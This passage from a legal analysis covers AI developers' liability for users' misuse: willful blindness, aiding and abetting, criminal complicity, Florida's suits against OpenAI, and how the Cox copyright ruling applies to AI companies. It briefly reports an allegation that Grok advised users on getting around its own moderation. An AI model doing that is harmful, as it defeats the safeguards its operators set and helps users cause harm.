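Keeping no logs has the best innocent explanation. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and a stored conversation can be stolen, leaked or subpoenaed. EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. Some business customers insist on a contract that bars the developer from storing anything. Developers of open-weight models cannot log the conversations people have with those models on their own machines.

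Timing and consistency help to test the privacy explanation. If a company deleted conversations after 30 days from its first day in business, for every product, the policy probably has little to do with avoiding liability. If it kept everything for advertising and stopped logging only its image editor a week after the first complaint, the explanation is much less credible. The company could also have protected privacy without giving up all knowledge, for example by checking requests automatically as they arrive and storing only those that appear to break the rules. (Deleting logs after a lawsuit has become likely is a separate wrong, for which courts can impose sanctions.)

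The Supreme Court did not say how its test applies when a company has both a legitimate and an improper motive. The test requires deliberate action to avoid learning the fact, so a genuine privacy policy that happens to leave the company ignorant should not satisfy it. A policy that managers adopted mainly to stay ignorant should satisfy the test, even if a lawyer later added a privacy justification. Many policies will fall between these two cases, and juries will have to infer the motive from emails and dates.

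### Monitoring creates the evidence

A rule that depends on specific knowledge can penalize the more careful developer. Suppose two developers have identical chatbots, each serving 1,000 scammers. The first reviews suspicious accounts and identifies 600 of the scammers. It closes 550 of their accounts, but because of a backlog it leaves the other 50 open for a month. The second reviews nothing. The first developer has stopped far more fraud, but it also has 50 files proving that it knew about a particular scammer and kept serving him, while the second can truthfully say that it had no such knowledge.

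Willful blindness only partly corrects this. It would apply to the second developer if managers had stopped a review program because of its findings. It may not apply to a developer that never started one, because the Supreme Court requires an active effort to avoid the truth.

*Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a short article in a Columbia journal, argues that limiting copyright liability to "actual knowledge only" would encourage AI companies to ignore obvious risks, although they are well placed to monitor and filter their systems. It also rejects liability regardless of knowledge, on the ground that this would discourage investment. The article argues from incentives and does not identify a company that cut back its monitoring to avoid liability, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

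The Cox ruling, three weeks later, changed the incentive in copyright cases. If knowledge can't make a company liable, the company can look for infringement without risking liability for what it finds, but it can also find infringement and do nothing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who disagreed with the majority's reasoning, complained that Cox was now free to abandon its system for responding to copyright notices.

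It is better to judge the developer by how it acted on what it knew. A developer that finds 600 scammers and closes 550 of their accounts is hard to describe as a willing participant in fraud, even if the other 50 stayed open too long. The *Tiffany* court reasoned similarly when it credited eBay's detection work. Negligence law also encourages monitoring, because a plaintiff can ask what a reasonable developer would have looked for, and a company that looked for nothing has the weaker defense. A developer's lawyer who recommends less monitoring to avoid secondary liability may be making a negligence claim easier to win.

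More monitoring is not always better. It exposes innocent people's conversations to strangers, and its mistakes can have serious consequences when they lead to a call to the police.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

Families of people killed and injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 are suing OpenAI, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. It considered alerting the Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, it found that the attacker had opened a second account.

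These are admissions of fact, not legal fault. The families still have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to the victims and that its conduct helped cause the harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the community in April. NPR reports that OpenAI responded to the suits by saying it had a "zero tolerance" policy for using its tools to assist in violence.

The ban is evidence that OpenAI enforced this policy and that it had specific knowledge of this user. OpenAI can't say that it never noticed this user among hundreds of millions. But knowing that a person writes about violence differs from knowing that the person will attack a school, so the evidence about what OpenAI's reviewers believed will matter a great deal. The useful documents would be the messages that led to the ban, the reviewers' notes about them, and the reasons the final decision-maker gave at the time.

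If OpenAI did not realize that the banned user had returned, it had no actual knowledge of who owned the second account. The families could then argue that OpenAI was negligent in not having a better way to recognize returning users. To prove willful blindness, they would need to show something more, such as a decision to ignore a match between the two accounts. If the conversations on the second account were harmless, spotting it might not have affected the attack, though it might have prompted someone to look at the old file again.

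It is difficult to set a threshold for calling the police, even if any threshold that let this case through seems too high after the shooting. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a detection system catches 99% of planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is right. Human review can improve those odds, and OpenAI had reviewed this account before deciding not to call the police. A court would have to judge the reviewers' decision on the information they had in June 2025.

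Failing to call the police looks more like negligence than like helping the attacker. OpenAI cut off the account it knew about, which is close to the opposite of helping the account's owner. The families would have a better chance if they could show that the law imposed a duty to warn.

### When knowledge becomes assistance

A company aids and abets a wrong when it helps someone commit it and does so with a sufficiently guilty state of mind. The Supreme Court has examined this twice since 2023 and both times required more than knowledge that customers were doing harm.

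In 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, the family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that makes people liable for aiding international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their services, profited from advertisements beside its posts, recommended those posts to likely viewers, and removed too few of them.

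The Court unanimously dismissed the claim. According to the official summary, reproduced in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities, but not that they knowingly gave substantial help to the nightclub attack. Courts weigh the defendant's knowledge and the amount of help together, so a defendant that gave little help must have had a guiltier mind, and the reverse. Both were weak here because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user, nobody alleged that ISIS had planned the attack on their platforms, and the complaint was mostly about their failure to act.

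Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers failed in 2025 for similar reasons. Federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, but Mexico tried to use an exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. The Court had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, and accepted that they could have done more to find the dealers responsible. But Mexico did not identify those dealers or point to a particular illegal sale. The manufacturers also sold through independent distributors and, by Mexico's own account, treated honest and dishonest dealers alike.

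Kagan used a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales, to show what would be enough. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine as the average doctor needed. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure selling after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. Together, the quantity, the warning and the sales effort showed that the company wanted the illegal trade to continue.

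These decisions help AI developers considerably. A general-purpose chatbot available to everyone on the same terms is more like a social network than like Direct Sales, and a developer does not join its users' crimes merely because it could have built better safeguards. A written prohibition adds only a little to that defense, since Twitter's rules against terrorism were not the reason it won.

Composing a user's message is still different from passing it on. ISIS members wrote the posts that Twitter carried, but when a user asks a chatbot to write threats to a former partner, the developer's product writes them. A plaintiff could argue that writing the threats is substantial assistance, and an act rather than an omission. The developer would answer that its servers do this automatically, without anyone at the company choosing to help the user. Both points seem right, so assistance would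 be easier to prove than it was against Twitter, but a guilty mind would still be hard to prove. Because courts weigh these two requirements together, a developer that learned about such a user and left the account open would be in a much worse position than Twitter was.

Sotomayor's opinion in the Supreme Court's Cox case explains most clearly how such knowledge can lead to liability. Joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, she would have let copyright owners rely on the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which requires intent but lets a court infer it. Under a long-standing principle of tort law, a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain to follow counts as having intended it, even if they did not want it. Her example is someone who hands a gun to a person, certain that the person will use it to shoot somebody.

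She nevertheless agreed that Cox, an internet provider, should win. Record companies had sent it 163,148 notices of copying in about two years. Each notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served whole universities or smaller internet providers. Cox might know that a connection would almost certainly be used for more illegal copying, but not who would do it.

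A company that runs a chatbot often knows more than Cox did. It can link a request to an account and read both the request and the model's output. Suppose a reviewer reads a conversation in which a user names a former partner, describes a month of harassment and asks for another set of threats. If the company leaves the account open and the model keeps writing threats, Sotomayor's reasoning fits fairly well. It fits badly when the user has only voiced violent thoughts, because most people who do that never act on them, so the company knows of only a small chance of violence rather than a near certainty.

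Her view won two votes, so it is not the law of copyright. It may still be useful elsewhere, because the principle she relied on comes from general tort law, not the Copyright Act. The decisions about Twitter and the gun makers both interpreted federal statutes, so they do not settle every case against an AI developer. State courts may find the reasoning persuasive when they apply their own law of aiding and abetting, but they do not have to follow it. In the Mexican case, Jackson left open whether the same business practices might count as aiding and abetting under other statutes or the common law.

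### Criminal complicity and Florida's cases

Criminal law generally requires more than knowledge. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, a prosecutor alleging aiding and abetting must typically show that the defendant acted with the purpose of making the crime succeed. One of the two American prosecutions the guide compares involved Backpage, a classified advertising website whose managers knew that many customers were selling sex. The indictment alleged that the managers also edited advertisements to remove explicit wording and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more.

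FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from federal agencies. Prosecutors charged the company in 2014 but dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like its other customers, and they were a small part of its business. Just Security concludes that it matters how detailed the help is, whether it mainly benefits criminals, and whether the company built its business around them.

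The level of detail in a chatbot's help is an awkward measure of its developer's intent. A Backpage employee who rewrote an advertisement had chosen to help with that particular deal. A chatbot gives every user detailed, individual answers, so a detailed answer to a criminal does not show that anyone at the company wanted the crime. Better evidence would be a decision by managers, such as weakening a safeguard because it was driving away customers who used the product for fraud.

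In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the U.S. Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of neutral tools who had no criminal intent should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking to the digital-asset industry, but he also said that the law is neutral about technology. The speech does not bind state prosecutors.

Prosecutors can sometimes avoid having to prove purpose by charging the company with its own reckless conduct. Just Security's guide gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbor in San Francisco after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control. California's highest court held that a murder conviction could rest on her awareness that she was endangering life. By analogy, a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that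 people were using its model to cause specific and serious harm, and still refused to adopt feasible safeguards. The guide describes the present risk as low. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the fuel tank of its Pinto car, even though prosecutors argued that executives had known of the danger and put costs first.

Florida is testing both criminal and civil liability against OpenAI. In April 2025 a Florida State University student shot seven people on campus, killing two, after allegedly using ChatGPT to plan the attack. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation. CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*, which mainly covers a private suit over the shooting, reports that the state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on harm to users and others and on cooperation with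 the police. In response to the investigation, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity.

An investigation does not always lead to a charge, and a charge of complicity would be difficult to prove. Florida's standard jury instruction requires a conscious intent that the crime take place. OpenAI's rules against violence are some evidence that it had no such intent, although its ordinary commercial interests are probably better evidence. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would not require intent, but prosecutors would have to show something close to utter disregard for human life and prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths.

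On 1 June 2026 the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman personally, the first by any state over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. NPR reports that the suit accuses them of aiding and abetting mass shooters, failing to warn users of the product's dangers and marketing it as safe, including for children. Uthmeier said the penalties could reach billions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including parental controls and a tool that estimates a user's age.

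Florida has one advantage over Mexico in arguing aiding and abetting, because it can name the shooter and the crime. It would still have to show what OpenAI knew about him before the attack. The subpoenaed policies and training materials may show that the company expected some users to plan violence, but that is only general awareness. An automated warning about his account, a reviewer's note or a decision to leave a warning unread would help the state far more.

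## Did the developer encourage the use or build the product for it?

A reviewer's note about the gunman's account could matter a great deal in Florida's case against OpenAI, but such a note would not be enough in a copyright case. Since March 2026, to hold a company liable for contributing to its customers' infringement, a copyright owner has had to prove that the company intended its service to be used for infringement. The Supreme Court accepts only two kinds of proof of that intent. The owner can show that the company actively encouraged infringement (inducement) or that the service has no substantial lawful use (a tailored service).

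The Court set this rule in a case about Cox, an internet provider that forbade infringement in its contracts but almost never closed an account for it. No other Supreme Court decision comes as close to addressing how much legal weight a rarely enforced prohibition carries.

### From a silent film to the video recorder

For over a century, American courts have treated encouraging illegal use as worse than knowing it might happen. The Kalem Company filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the reels to distributors, and theaters showed them to paying audiences. In 1911 the Supreme Court held Kalem liable for those showings. The Court reasoned that a seller would not be liable merely for knowing that a buyer might break the law, but that Kalem had advertised its films for exactly this kind of showing (quoted by law professor Tyler Ochoa in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows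 Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026).

Seventy years later, Universal and Disney were suing Sony for selling the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because viewers used it to copy programs from television. The justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had second thoughts, and after a second hearing the Court ruled 5–4 for Sony in January 1984. Most Betamax owners taped programs to watch them later. Some copyright holders, including the major sports leagues, did not object to this, and the Court held that such taping was fair use even when the copyright holder did object.

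Sony knew that some customers would infringe, but the Court refused to infer from this that Sony wanted them to, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court took the idea from patent law, where someone who sells an ordinary part is not liable just because a buyer puts it into an infringing device. It is fair to presume that a seller intends infringement when the product is good for nothing else. Applying that presumption to a product with substantial lawful uses would let copyright owners control something that other people are entitled to buy.

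### How Grokster and StreamCast showed their intent

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Grokster and StreamCast disputed that figure but conceded that most downloads were infringing. They relied on the Betamax decision, pointing out that people could also use the software to share Shakespeare's plays, and a federal appeals court ruled for them.

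In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. In an opinion reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, Justice David Souter explained that judges may not presume a bad purpose from the product alone but may consider other evidence of one. The Court found the evidence of inducement strong enough for a trial, so it sent the case back without holding the companies liable.

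Souter cited three kinds of evidence. First, both companies pursued former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service then facing legal challenges. StreamCast advertised to people who had Napster-compatible software, and Grokster steered people who searched the web for "Napster" to its own site. Second, neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organizations it suspected of monitoring infringement. Third, both made their money from ads shown while people used the software, so they earned more when people copied more, and most of the copying was illegal.

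The pursuit of Napster's users mattered most, because it showed directly whom the companies wanted as customers and why. The advertising income and the failure to filter only strengthened a case that rested on other evidence. Souter wrote that the advertising income alone would not have justified inferring unlawful intent, and he added in a footnote that a failure to filter alone would not be enough either.

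When copyright owners threatened Grokster, it apparently emailed its users warnings about infringing files, but it never blocked anyone from continuing to share them. Souter mentioned the emails only while describing how little the companies had done to stop infringement. A company can easily send such warnings while its advertising attracts the people it is warning.

Some of StreamCast's most damaging advertisements may never have run, but Souter thought this made no difference, because drafts can reveal a company's purpose as well as published advertisements can. StreamCast's chief technology officer had said of launching one service, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", since a lawsuit would bring publicity. An AI developer should therefore expect a plaintiff to ask for rejected slogans, sales presentations and lists of the customers it hoped to attract. Ordinary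 technical support and product updates, however, do not amount to inducement.

### Cox's written ban and its 32 terminations

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Its contract forbade them to use the connection to "post, copy, transmit, or disseminate" infringing content. A firm that tracked file sharing for Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices.

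Cox told the courts that its response became stricter as notices about an account accumulated. After the second notice, it warned the subscriber. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded to the warning. If notices still came, it suspended the service until the subscriber phoned and listened to another warning. After 13 notices, Cox could terminate the service.

In about two years, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also pointed to statements by employees who were frustrated with the infringement notices and did not want to lose subscribers' payments by acting on them. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified.

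Both sides' numbers could be right. If most people stop after a warning or a suspension, few will ever reach a thirteenth notice. But the 98% figure leaves out infringement that the tracking software missed. It also doesn't explain why Cox kept serving the subscribers who continued to infringe, which was the record companies' complaint.

The jury sided with the record companies and awarded them $1 billion for 10,017 works. The appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement but set aside the $1 billion, because it rejected a second theory on which the jury had also relied, and it wanted a new jury to decide the damages. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory infringement as well. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and six joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, which said that intent can be proved only by showing that a provider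 induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

Thomas applied that rule to Cox in one paragraph. Cox had not encouraged its subscribers to infringe. The record companies had no evidence that it marketed its service for infringement, and it had "repeatedly discouraged" infringement by sending warnings, suspending service and terminating accounts. Internet access also plainly has many lawful uses. Thomas mentioned the contractual ban when he set out the facts, but not in this paragraph, where he credited Cox for acting against infringement but not expressly for prohibiting it.

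He recorded the argument about the 32 terminations and the 98% but did not decide whether Cox had done enough. Under his rule he didn't need to, because even a feeble attempt to discourage infringement is not encouragement. He also relied on Souter's footnote, which says that a court can't find a company liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement.

The appeals court had seen the same evidence differently, concluding that Cox had traced repeated infringement to particular subscribers, believed it would continue, and kept serving them to protect its revenue. Someone who keeps helping after learning this is arguably doing more than failing to prevent a wrong. But Thomas treated the appeals court's reasoning as imposing liability for knowing about infringement and failing to act, which the Court's earlier cases had rejected.

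The way Cox earned its money supports his conclusion. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox would have earned the same amount if every one of them had stopped infringing. Cox kept infringing subscribers because it wanted their fees, but that doesn't show it wanted them to copy music. Grokster's income, by contrast, rose with the copying. Some AI developers charge a fixed subscription, as Cox did, while others charge for each image and so earn a little more every time they fulfill a forbidden request. Even then, the extra income would only support other evidence of intent.

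It is less clear whether a company that had a ban but did nothing to enforce it would be liable. Taken literally, Thomas's rule protects that company too, as long as it does not encourage infringement and its service has substantial lawful uses. Sotomayor read the rule that way. In her example, a customer tells a new internet provider that the last one cut him off after years of piracy, and the new provider can still sell him a connection without becoming liable. But Cox had sent warnings and suspended accounts, so the Court did not have to rule on a company that had done nothing. At least one lower court has already used that difference.

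### How judges have applied Cox

Several AI developers have since cited Cox in their own defense. The main rulings so far concern complaints rather than evidence.

| Case | Ruling and stage | Conduct at issue | Result for the contributory claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grecco v. Twitter* | 31 March 2026, on the complaint | Allegedly ignoring more than 100 notices about specific photographs | It may proceed |
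| *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* | 5 May 2026, motion to dismiss | Allegedly giving customers scripts that download pirated books | It may proceed |
| *Disney v. MiniMax* | 22 May 2026, motion to dismiss | Allegedly advertising a video generator with the studios' characters | It may proceed |
| Newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft | August 2026, after the newspapers gave up the claim | Allegedly contributing to infringement by users | Dismissed for good |

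In the first three cases, the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the defendants can still win on the evidence.

The Chinese company MiniMax runs a video generator called Hailuo AI. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram that featured AI-made versions of the studios' superheroes. MiniMax also allegedly paid Instagram users to promote the service with such images. The judge held that this targeted advertising was enough to plead inducement. The advertising resembles Kalem's in the 1911 case. If a company advertises with Spider-Man, a clause in its terms telling users to respect copyright is weak evidence that it wanted them to do so.

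The same studios are also suing Midjourney, the image-generation company. In July, Midjourney asked for judgment without a trial on the contributory claim (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026)). The studios replied that Cox does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). On 25 August, Midjourney answered that the studios had not alleged the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires, and that they were partly blaming it for what third parties did (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). The motion appears to be undecided. This dispute is closer than the one over Hailuo because the two sides disagree about whether Midjourney promoted infringement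 at all.

The chipmaker NVIDIA argued for a narrow meaning of encouragement. Three authors are suing it over the Pile, a collection of training data that included about 196,640 books from an illegal online library. They say NVIDIA trained its own models on the Pile and then gave customers scripts (short programs) to download and prepare it. In its brief, NVIDIA (2026) gave outward-facing promotion as an example of inducement and said the plaintiffs had alleged none. It argued that it had merely included an optional setting that a customer could use to get the Pile.

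Judge Jon Tigar disagreed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he ruled that advertising is only one example of inducement and that writing and distributing code to fetch infringing files can be another. This fits Souter's opinion, which treated a message to users as the best evidence of inducement but not the only kind. The ruling's reach is less clear, because a general chatbot performs whatever task the user describes, unlike a script that does one unlawful job for the customer by downloading a particular collection of pirated books.

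The Grecco ruling is harder to reconcile with Cox. A photographer's company sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices identifying its pictures, and Twitter allegedly did nothing. The judge distinguished Cox in a footnote because the company in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a media law firm, takes the ruling to mean that a company with an active compliance program is safer than one that ignores every notice. That may be sound advice, but this reading comes close to reviving the rule that Thomas rejected, because ignoring a notice is inaction with knowledge. As Ochoa points out, a literal reading of Cox requires an affirmative step to promote infringement even when the company knows about specific files.

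Another court did read Cox literally. A man named Lee, who enforces music copyrights, sent eBay many notices about karaoke machines that allegedly contained unlicensed songs. eBay apparently removed the listings he reported, but he wanted it to keep similar ones from returning. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court did not accept that eBay had induced infringement by knowingly letting listings remain active. Lee had no lawyer, so the court may not have heard the best arguments for his side. His case also differs from the photographer's, since eBay had a record of enforcement and Twitter allegedly had none. But if Lee's court was right that knowingly leaving listings up is not inducement, it is hard to see why the number of ignored notices should change the answer.

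The newspapers' suits show most clearly how much Cox changed. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the New York Times proceed with its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by ChatGPT users. He distinguished ChatGPT from the Betamax partly because Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale, whereas the AI companies had a continuing relationship with theirs. After Cox, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim, and in June 2026 the Times dropped it (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026)). In August Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims of "material contribution" against both companies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

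He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft, but only because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints so late. So he did not decide whether a timely claim of inducement against an AI company would satisfy Cox. The newspapers can still pursue claims that don't depend on what users did, such as the claim that OpenAI itself copied their articles to train its models.

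### The product or one of its features?

NVIDIA also lost on the question of tailoring, at least for now, because Tigar focused on a small part of its product. The company argued that its toolkit for building language models was a general platform with many lawful uses, like internet access. The authors did not dispute that. They based their claim on the scripts, which they said had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and Tigar agreed that he should examine the scripts.

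The outcome can depend on whether a judge examines the whole model or only part of it. A general-purpose model as a whole is almost never a tailored service. The Court has never said what share of use must be lawful. In the Grokster case, Justice Stephen Breyer considered about 10% enough, which was close to the share of taping that copyright owners had authorized in Sony's case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to excuse the companies without a trial. A chatbot that people use for homework, code and letters would easily pass either justice's test.

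A single feature might lack lawful uses even if the product as a whole has many. Suppose an image company adds a button that is labeled with the name of a cartoon film and only puts that film's characters into the user's picture. The rest of the product may be lawful, but the company chose to build the button, and a court could examine it separately. The same reasoning could extend by analogy beyond copyright. An image editor like Grok's has many lawful uses, but a preset that undresses whoever is in the photograph would be much closer to NVIDIA's scripts.

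Without some limit, a plaintiff could divide up any product until one piece had no lawful use. For example, a plaintiff might single out a model's "ability to draw Mickey Mouse", even though nobody built that ability separately and it comes from the same training that lets the model draw other mice. A sensible limit would be to examine a component by itself only if the company built or distributed it separately, as with a script, a preset or an add-on model. That would cover NVIDIA's scripts without treating every general model as a bundle of tailored services. But it would not cover a developer that knowingly trained a model on material useful mainly for infringement without creating a separate component.

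The authors suing NVIDIA still have to prove what the scripts did and why NVIDIA wrote them. The Pile contained much besides the books, and if customers commonly used the scripts to get that other material, NVIDIA would have a good answer to the claim that the scripts had no lawful use.

### Carrying a file and making a picture

Cox did not make or store the music its subscribers shared, and its main way to stop a persistent infringer was to cut off everyone who used the same connection. When an AI developer runs its own model, its system produces the picture or text, and the developer can often refuse one request and still answer the next.

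This difference makes AI companies look less deserving of Cox's protection. Ochoa thinks that losing internet access is an excessive penalty for alleged copyright infringement, but that objection has little force when the penalty is a refusal to draw a particular superhero. The difference may not change the legal result, though. Thomas described how little Cox could know and control, but his rule depends on the company's intent, not on how easily it could prevent infringement. A developer that could easily block infringing pictures and doesn't is careless, but it has not necessarily encouraged anyone to make them.

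Judge Stein's earlier distinction also looks weak now. Cox billed its subscribers every month, received notices about them and could disconnect them, and it still won. An AI developer's opponents therefore can't get around the decision merely by showing that the developer has continuing contact with its users. Ochoa fairly criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not take back a Betamax after selling it, whereas a company that provides a service can stop once it learns what a customer is doing.

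Plaintiffs have a stronger argument in the fact that the model makes the copy. If a court decides that the developer is doing the copying, the developer is directly liable, and Cox does not apply because it concerns liability for someone else's infringement. The studios are making both direct and secondary claims against MiniMax, and Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge allowed both to proceed. The studios say that Hailuo's videos often contained details of costume and background that the user had not asked for, which helps them argue that the company's system, and not just the user, was responsible for the copying. MiniMax can reply that the system produced nothing until a user asked for it.

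It is also unclear whether a model's output can count as encouragement by its developer. Souter counted it against Grokster and StreamCast that they had helped users who emailed questions about copyrighted films. Virginia alleges that Grok similarly advised users on getting around its own moderation. On its own, such advice is instruction in a forbidden use, which is a classic form of inducement. But at Grokster and StreamCast, people chose to answer the emails. A chatbot's reply is weaker evidence of what its developer wanted, especially if the developer had trained it to refuse. The evidence would be much stronger if managers learned that the model was giving such advice and decided not to change it, or if the advice followed from instructions the company had written.

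The parts of the product that people at the company choose are easier to judge, such as the home page examples, suggested prompts for new users, preset names and gallery pictures. A developer that bans images of copyrighted characters but then puts one in its gallery gives a plaintiff evidence much like MiniMax's advertisements. The picture is weaker evidence if a user uploaded it to a gallery that nobody at the company reviews.

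Open-weight models are more like the Betamax, because they usually have many lawful uses and the developer loses control of them once people download them. But Grokster and StreamCast could not control their software after download either, and that did not protect them from liability. For an open-weight developer, the most damaging evidence will probably be in the launch announcement, the sample code and the names of any specialized versions.

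### Should courts ask about a safer design instead?

Under Cox, a judge in a contributory copyright case doesn't have to consider whether the company could easily have prevented the infringement. Peter Menell and David Nimmer, two copyright scholars, argued in 2007 that this should be the main question. They proposed borrowing a test from product liability. A court would ask whether a different design was feasible when the company released the product, and whether that design would have reduced infringement by more than it reduced the product's usefulness. In their view, Sony would still have won, because the available changes to the Betamax would have hurt ordinary viewers and done little for the studios.

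An expanded version of this test would suit AI better, because a developer keeps making choices after it releases a model. A court could look at the developer's processes as well as its software, including whether it asked outsiders to attack the model to find weaknesses, filtered requests and outputs, removed repeat offenders, and let independent researchers examine the system. A developer that had adopted reasonable measures could receive some protection from liability.

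Suppose a developer could add a filter that stops 900 of every 1,000 requests for copyrighted characters and wrongly refuses five of every 1,000 lawful requests. Under the design test, a developer that left the filter out would have to explain why. It might say the filter was too slow or blocked parodies, which are often lawful. Under Cox, the missing filter would matter only if other evidence suggested that the developer wanted people to infringe.

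The design test is attractive because it would make a written ban nearly irrelevant unless the developer backed it with effective measures. But the test would be expensive to apply, since models change every few months and the developer usually has most of the information about what was feasible at the time. It could also discourage research on safeguards, because a company that invents a good filter proves that one is feasible and may then have to use it. That risk seems smaller than it sounds, since developers also want filters for commercial reasons and an outside firm could profit by inventing one.

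After Cox, though, lower courts can't adopt the design test for contributory copyright infringement. Judge Posner used a similar test in Aimster, requiring a service with substantial infringing uses to show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Cox, which limits liability to inducement or a service tailored to infringement. Congress could still add a design test to the Copyright Act, and state courts can already consider safer designs in ordinary product liability cases.

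### Where Cox stops

Even within copyright, Cox did not change one form of secondary liability, vicarious liability. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to control the infringer and gains a direct financial benefit from the infringement. The copyright owner does not have to prove that the company intended or even knew about the infringement.

A usage policy can help the plaintiff prove control. Ochoa notes that most courts have treated the power to terminate a user's access as enough control, and AI developers routinely reserve that power in their terms. The plaintiff must also prove that the developer benefited financially and directly from the infringement, which is often harder. In the record companies' case against Cox, the appeals court held that Cox's flat monthly fees were not a direct benefit from infringement. An AI company could be at greater risk if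 some customers subscribed because its model would draw characters that competing models would not.

Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA but let the authors try again. Loeb & Loeb explain that the authors had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting or using the books. They also had not shown that access to the Pile attracted customers. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers would find it harder to deny control, because it can block the user and the request.

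Trademark law may change next. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer shares responsibility for trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa observes that the Court rejected almost the same rule for copyright in Cox, and predicts that defendants will attack the trademark rule and that the appeals courts will disagree over it. Until the Court takes such a case, a developer that knowingly lets a customer generate counterfeit labels can't assume that Cox protects it.

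Cox is not binding in cases about fraud, harassment or a death. Thomas based his rule on features of copyright law: the Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, the Court was unwilling to expand it without Congress, and the patent statute, which has historically influenced copyright, recognizes the same two forms of secondary liability as his rule. These features don't determine how a state court should rule when a woman sues over a fake nude image. If she alleges that the developer encouraged users to make such images, the developer's lawyers will cite Cox as persuasive authority, and she will look for the kind of advertising that hurt Grokster. If she alleges negligence instead, she does not have to prove encouragement, and a record like Cox's, with 32 terminations for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills, could become her main evidence.

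## Does a safe harbor or immunity apply?

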